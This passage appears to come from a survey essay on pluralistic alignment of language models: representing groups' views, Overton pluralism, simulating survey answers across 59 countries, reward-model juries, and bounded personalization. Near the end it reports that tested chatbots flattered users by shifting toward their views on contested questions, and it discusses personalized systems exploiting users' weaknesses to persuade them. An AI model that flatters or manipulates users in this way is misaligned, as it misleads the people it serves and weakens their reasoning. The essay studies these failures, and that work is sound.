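Each of these aims differs from giving each user the answer she prefers. If the model doesn't know who is asking and picks its recommendation at random in proportion to the population's views, it matches the user's own view with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. A model that always recommended a broad expansion would match the user's view half the time. Matching a population makes sense for simulating a survey or for preventing everyone from reading the same recommendation, but it can lower the average gain.

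### Whose judgements count

The developer also has to decide whose judgements the model should represent. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as women over 60. To show why the choice matters, they use two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. The table adds a model that ignores the groups. Distance here means total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares.

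| | Group 1 choosing A | Group 2 choosing A | Total choosing A | Distance from each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Model that reverses the groups | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model that ignores the groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Both models match the total exactly, so a test against the whole population can't distinguish either of them from a model that represents both groups correctly. The example is hypothetical, and Wu and Bodhwani don't claim that any tested model reverses groups so neatly.

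Smaller groups can reveal such errors, but estimates for them are less precise. If half of a group holds a view and a survey reaches only ten of its members, the estimated share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. A model fitted to such estimates may learn nonexistent differences between groups.

Only 29 of the 70 works in the survey state both an aim and a measured human reference. Four of these pursue Overton pluralism, which means that answers should cover the range of views, and all four apply it to a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that applies it to a particular country or subgroup. An answer could therefore pass the existing tests and still leave out a dispute that matters mainly within a minority.

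### Covering the range of views

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 people, chosen to represent the United States, to rate how well eight language models' replies to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers clustered the ratings into opinion groups and calculated the OvertonScore, which is the share of groups that a reply represents above a threshold of 4.0. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. The models tested are from an earlier generation.

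Because the score is a share of groups, a small group counts as much as a large one. That protects minorities, but it also makes the score depend on how people are clustered. If a reply represents one group out of three, and the researchers split that group in two, the score rises from one third to one half even though neither the reply nor anyone's opinion has changed.

Sounding neutral doesn't seem to be enough to represent people. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that the OvertonScore has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality, so replies near the political centre tend to represent fewer groups. Listing more positions isn't enough either, because a model could invent some. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity, the share of presented views that people hold. A model that lists ten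 positions, including all three that people hold, has full coverage but a validity of 0.3.

Training can improve coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score better than the others. With five views to cover, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged a coverage score of 41.3 after this training, compared with 23.2 when simply prompted to give several views. With ten views, the scores were 24.0 and 14.4. Language models did the scoring, so these figures don't show whether more people would feel represented.

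### Following a stated perspective

A model that changes its answer when told to speak for a group hasn't necessarily become more faithful to that group. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring how much this steering reduces the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers. Suppose 60 per cent of a group supports a policy, and the model's support moves from 50 to 90 per cent when it is told to represent that group. The model has moved in the right direction, but it now exaggerates the group's support, and its distance from the group has grown from 0.1 to 0.3.

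Examples of a group's opinions can help a model more than the group's name alone. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model infer such examples without human labels. The method starts with random guesses about how a group would answer a set of questions, then searches for a set of answers in which the model can easily predict each one from the others. The resulting examples go into a chat model's prompt. The table compares them with examples based on human answers, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

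| Test | Perspective | Inferred examples | Human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (% correct) | country | 71.7 | 71.2 |
| OpinionQA (% correct) | US political affiliation | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Persona-Tailoring (% correct) | style of interaction | 78.7 | 79.2 |
| OvertonBench (score out of 5) | US political affiliation | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Consistency among the examples mattered more than the accuracy of each one. When the researchers used examples that were equally accurate but less consistent, scores on the two opinion surveys fell by about eight points. Compared with giving no examples, the method improved results considerably for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made results worse for Brazil. It also improved results for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

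The two survey tests count a group's most common answer as correct. A model that treated a 55 per cent majority as unanimous would score perfectly, although it would misrepresent almost half the group. Choosing consistent examples could add to the problem, because the most predictable member of a group may resemble its stereotype. That might be why Independents, who often don't follow a party line, gained nothing. Mahbub and colleagues suggest asking people the questions the model is least certain about, which worked better than collecting the same number of answers to arbitrary questions.

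### Matching the answers of 59 countries

Many papers measure how far models' answers differ from a population's, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) observes that few try to reduce the difference. Even a model that matches a group closely can leave out an answer some of its members gave. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a subgroup splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent among three answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

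Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, tested whether models could reproduce answers to 160 questions from the World Values Survey in 59 countries. They told each model to answer as a person from a particular country with two other specified attributes, such as age and income. They scored accuracy as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's spread of answers differs from the real one. They measured inequality between countries by dividing the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores by the average score.

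Nine open models simulated people's survey answers with average accuracies from 0.54 to 0.74, and most were more accurate for people from richer countries. In the survey, over 95 per cent of Iraqis and about 60 per cent of Americans said they trusted their family completely. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model on average, predicted around 40 per cent for both. Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100 per cent when asked in English whether Jordanians would prioritise freedom or security, although 90 per cent of Jordanians chose security. When asked in Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79 per cent.

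The researchers also tested whether preference training would help. They trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They used either DPO or GRPO, with labels from either humans or a GPT model. Most of the trained models were no more accurate than before, and in most settings the inequality between countries stayed about the same or grew. Human labels usually preserved accuracy better than GPT labels, but they didn't consistently reduce inequality.

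This is evidence against expecting ordinary pooled feedback to make a model more representative of the world, but it is weaker evidence about feedback collected for that purpose. Anthropic's US-based annotators were comparing chatbot replies, so their choices contain little information about what Jordanians think of freedom and security. The study measured how well models imitate survey respondents, but a Jordanian user could find a model more helpful after training even if it imitated Jordanians no better.

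Supplying the missing information worked more reliably. Adding the same subgroup's real answers to three related questions improved accuracy and equality for most models. With one method of selecting the questions, GLM-4-9B's inequality fell from 0.049 to 0.026. But this requires survey data on each subgroup, which are likely to be scarcest for the subgroups on which models do worst.

### A jury of personal reward models

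When a use requires a single decision, the developer needs a rule for choosing it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes letting personal reward models vote. The developer fits each model as a weighted mixture of shared basis rewards, as in LoRe, and selects some of the models as a jury. For each request, a language model proposes several varied answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As values change, the developer recruits new annotators, fits only their personal weights, and adds the resulting reward models to the jury pool.

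A pooled reward model also combines preferences by something close to a vote, but nobody can see the individual votes in it. With a jury, the developer chooses who votes and how to count the votes, and an auditor can check how each juror ranked the answers. Freedman favours instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of an answer doesn't change the result, which matters because language models produce many near-copies.

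For the proof of concept, Freedman simulated annotators from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries instead of using real people. The simulated annotators gave different weights to six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each century had two camps, such as traditionalists and reformists. Personal models fitted to the simulated choices correctly ordered 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of new answers. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, and Freedman repeated each vote with 200 randomly drawn juries.

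When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came equally from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. The table shows which century's favourite won most often with these mixed juries and its share of the 200 draws. Plurality counts only first-place votes, and Copeland's rule picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests.

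| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 16th (55%) | 16th (67%) | 20th (66%) | 20th (66%) |
| Marriage | 16th (47%) | 16th (41%) | 20th (70%) | 20th (80%) |
| Witchcraft | 16th and 20th (63%) | 16th and 20th (88%) | 16th and 20th (93%) | 16th and 20th (81%) |

The sixteenth-century jurors agreed among themselves much more than the other jurors did, which probably helped their favourite under the two rules that depend on first places. Borda and Copeland give more credit to an answer that many jurors rank fairly high. The random draw of jurors also mattered a great deal. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant-runoff voting won only 41 per cent of the draws, so a different jury from the same population would often have chosen another answer.

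Larger juries reduce this element of chance, but slowly. With six moral dimensions, Freedman's bound on the expected sampling error shrinks roughly with the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving the bound takes about 32 times as many jurors. Keeping jurors from earlier periods makes the jury larger but also more out of date. If a population's values move by at most δ per period and the jury includes jurors from the last ω periods, including the earlier jurors adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the distance between the jury's values and the population's.

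Like any model built on shared basis rewards, the jury can't represent a moral concern that those rewards omit. It also can't choose an answer that the language model never generates. Because the vote produces one winner, it is more useful to a forum that needs a moderation decision than to a user who wants to understand a dispute.

### Personal preferences and common standards

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers mostly shouldn't look for one answer. Every rule for combining preferences favours some values over others, and a pooled reward serves an average user who may not exist. Under pooled training, someone who is in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that doesn't match her preferences on any of the three. Gârbacea claims that personal models would help such users without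 making anyone else worse off.

That claim depends on how well personal models work. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. But Ryan and colleagues found that adding personas to a reward model with plenty of pooled data did not improve its predictions of real users' choices. The claim also assumes that an answer affects only the person who asked for it. A model that helps a user spread a rumour may benefit that user, but not the person the rumour is about.

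The first reason for common standards is such effects on other people. Shared standards also help users know what to expect and get fair treatment. They make developers easier to hold to account, because an auditor who tests one of a billion different personal models learns little about the rest.

Gârbacea accepts much of this and proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, length, format and technical level can vary freely. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users require safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties stay the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues had already proposed a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements for personalised models in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023). Sorensen and colleagues call for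 continued debate about how far customisation should go.

Most of the dispute is therefore about where to draw the boundary, and people's different concepts lead them to disagree about that too. In the painkiller example, two annotators could regard dosage figures as safety-critical information that every user should get, while the third regards them as dangerous advice that nobody should get. All three could accept Gârbacea's categories and still want opposite policies. Gârbacea proposes a transparent process that people can contest, similar to how legal systems make rules for citizens with different values. Such a process could make the result legitimate, but it would still impose one standard on people who disagree with it.

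Manipulation is a harder objection to answer. A system that has information about a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses can choose the argument most likely to persuade her. Gârbacea replies that pushing everyone towards majority preferences is also manipulation, and cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is a real drawback of uniform models, but they don't use information about one person's weaknesses to persuade her, so the objection stands. Limits on what the system may store and infer address it more directly.

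Personal models could also weaken public discussion. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) points out that a model can reflect a population's views while agreeing with every individual. If a chatbot endorsed each user's opinion about car-free streets, its answers would split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, like the population, but no user would encounter a different view. The paper argues that models should acknowledge the limits of a view, point out conflicts between values, and change position in response to reasons rather than pressure. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often shifted towards the user's view on contested questions but did poorly at revising their positions for good reasons.

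Gârbacea's remedy is to maximise each user's satisfaction while requiring that the user also sees a variety of views. Many users may welcome this, since people can enjoy agreement and still not want a filter bubble. For those who don't, the requirement is another standard applied to everyone, and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own proposal, because people can also disagree about what counts as a good reason to change one's mind.
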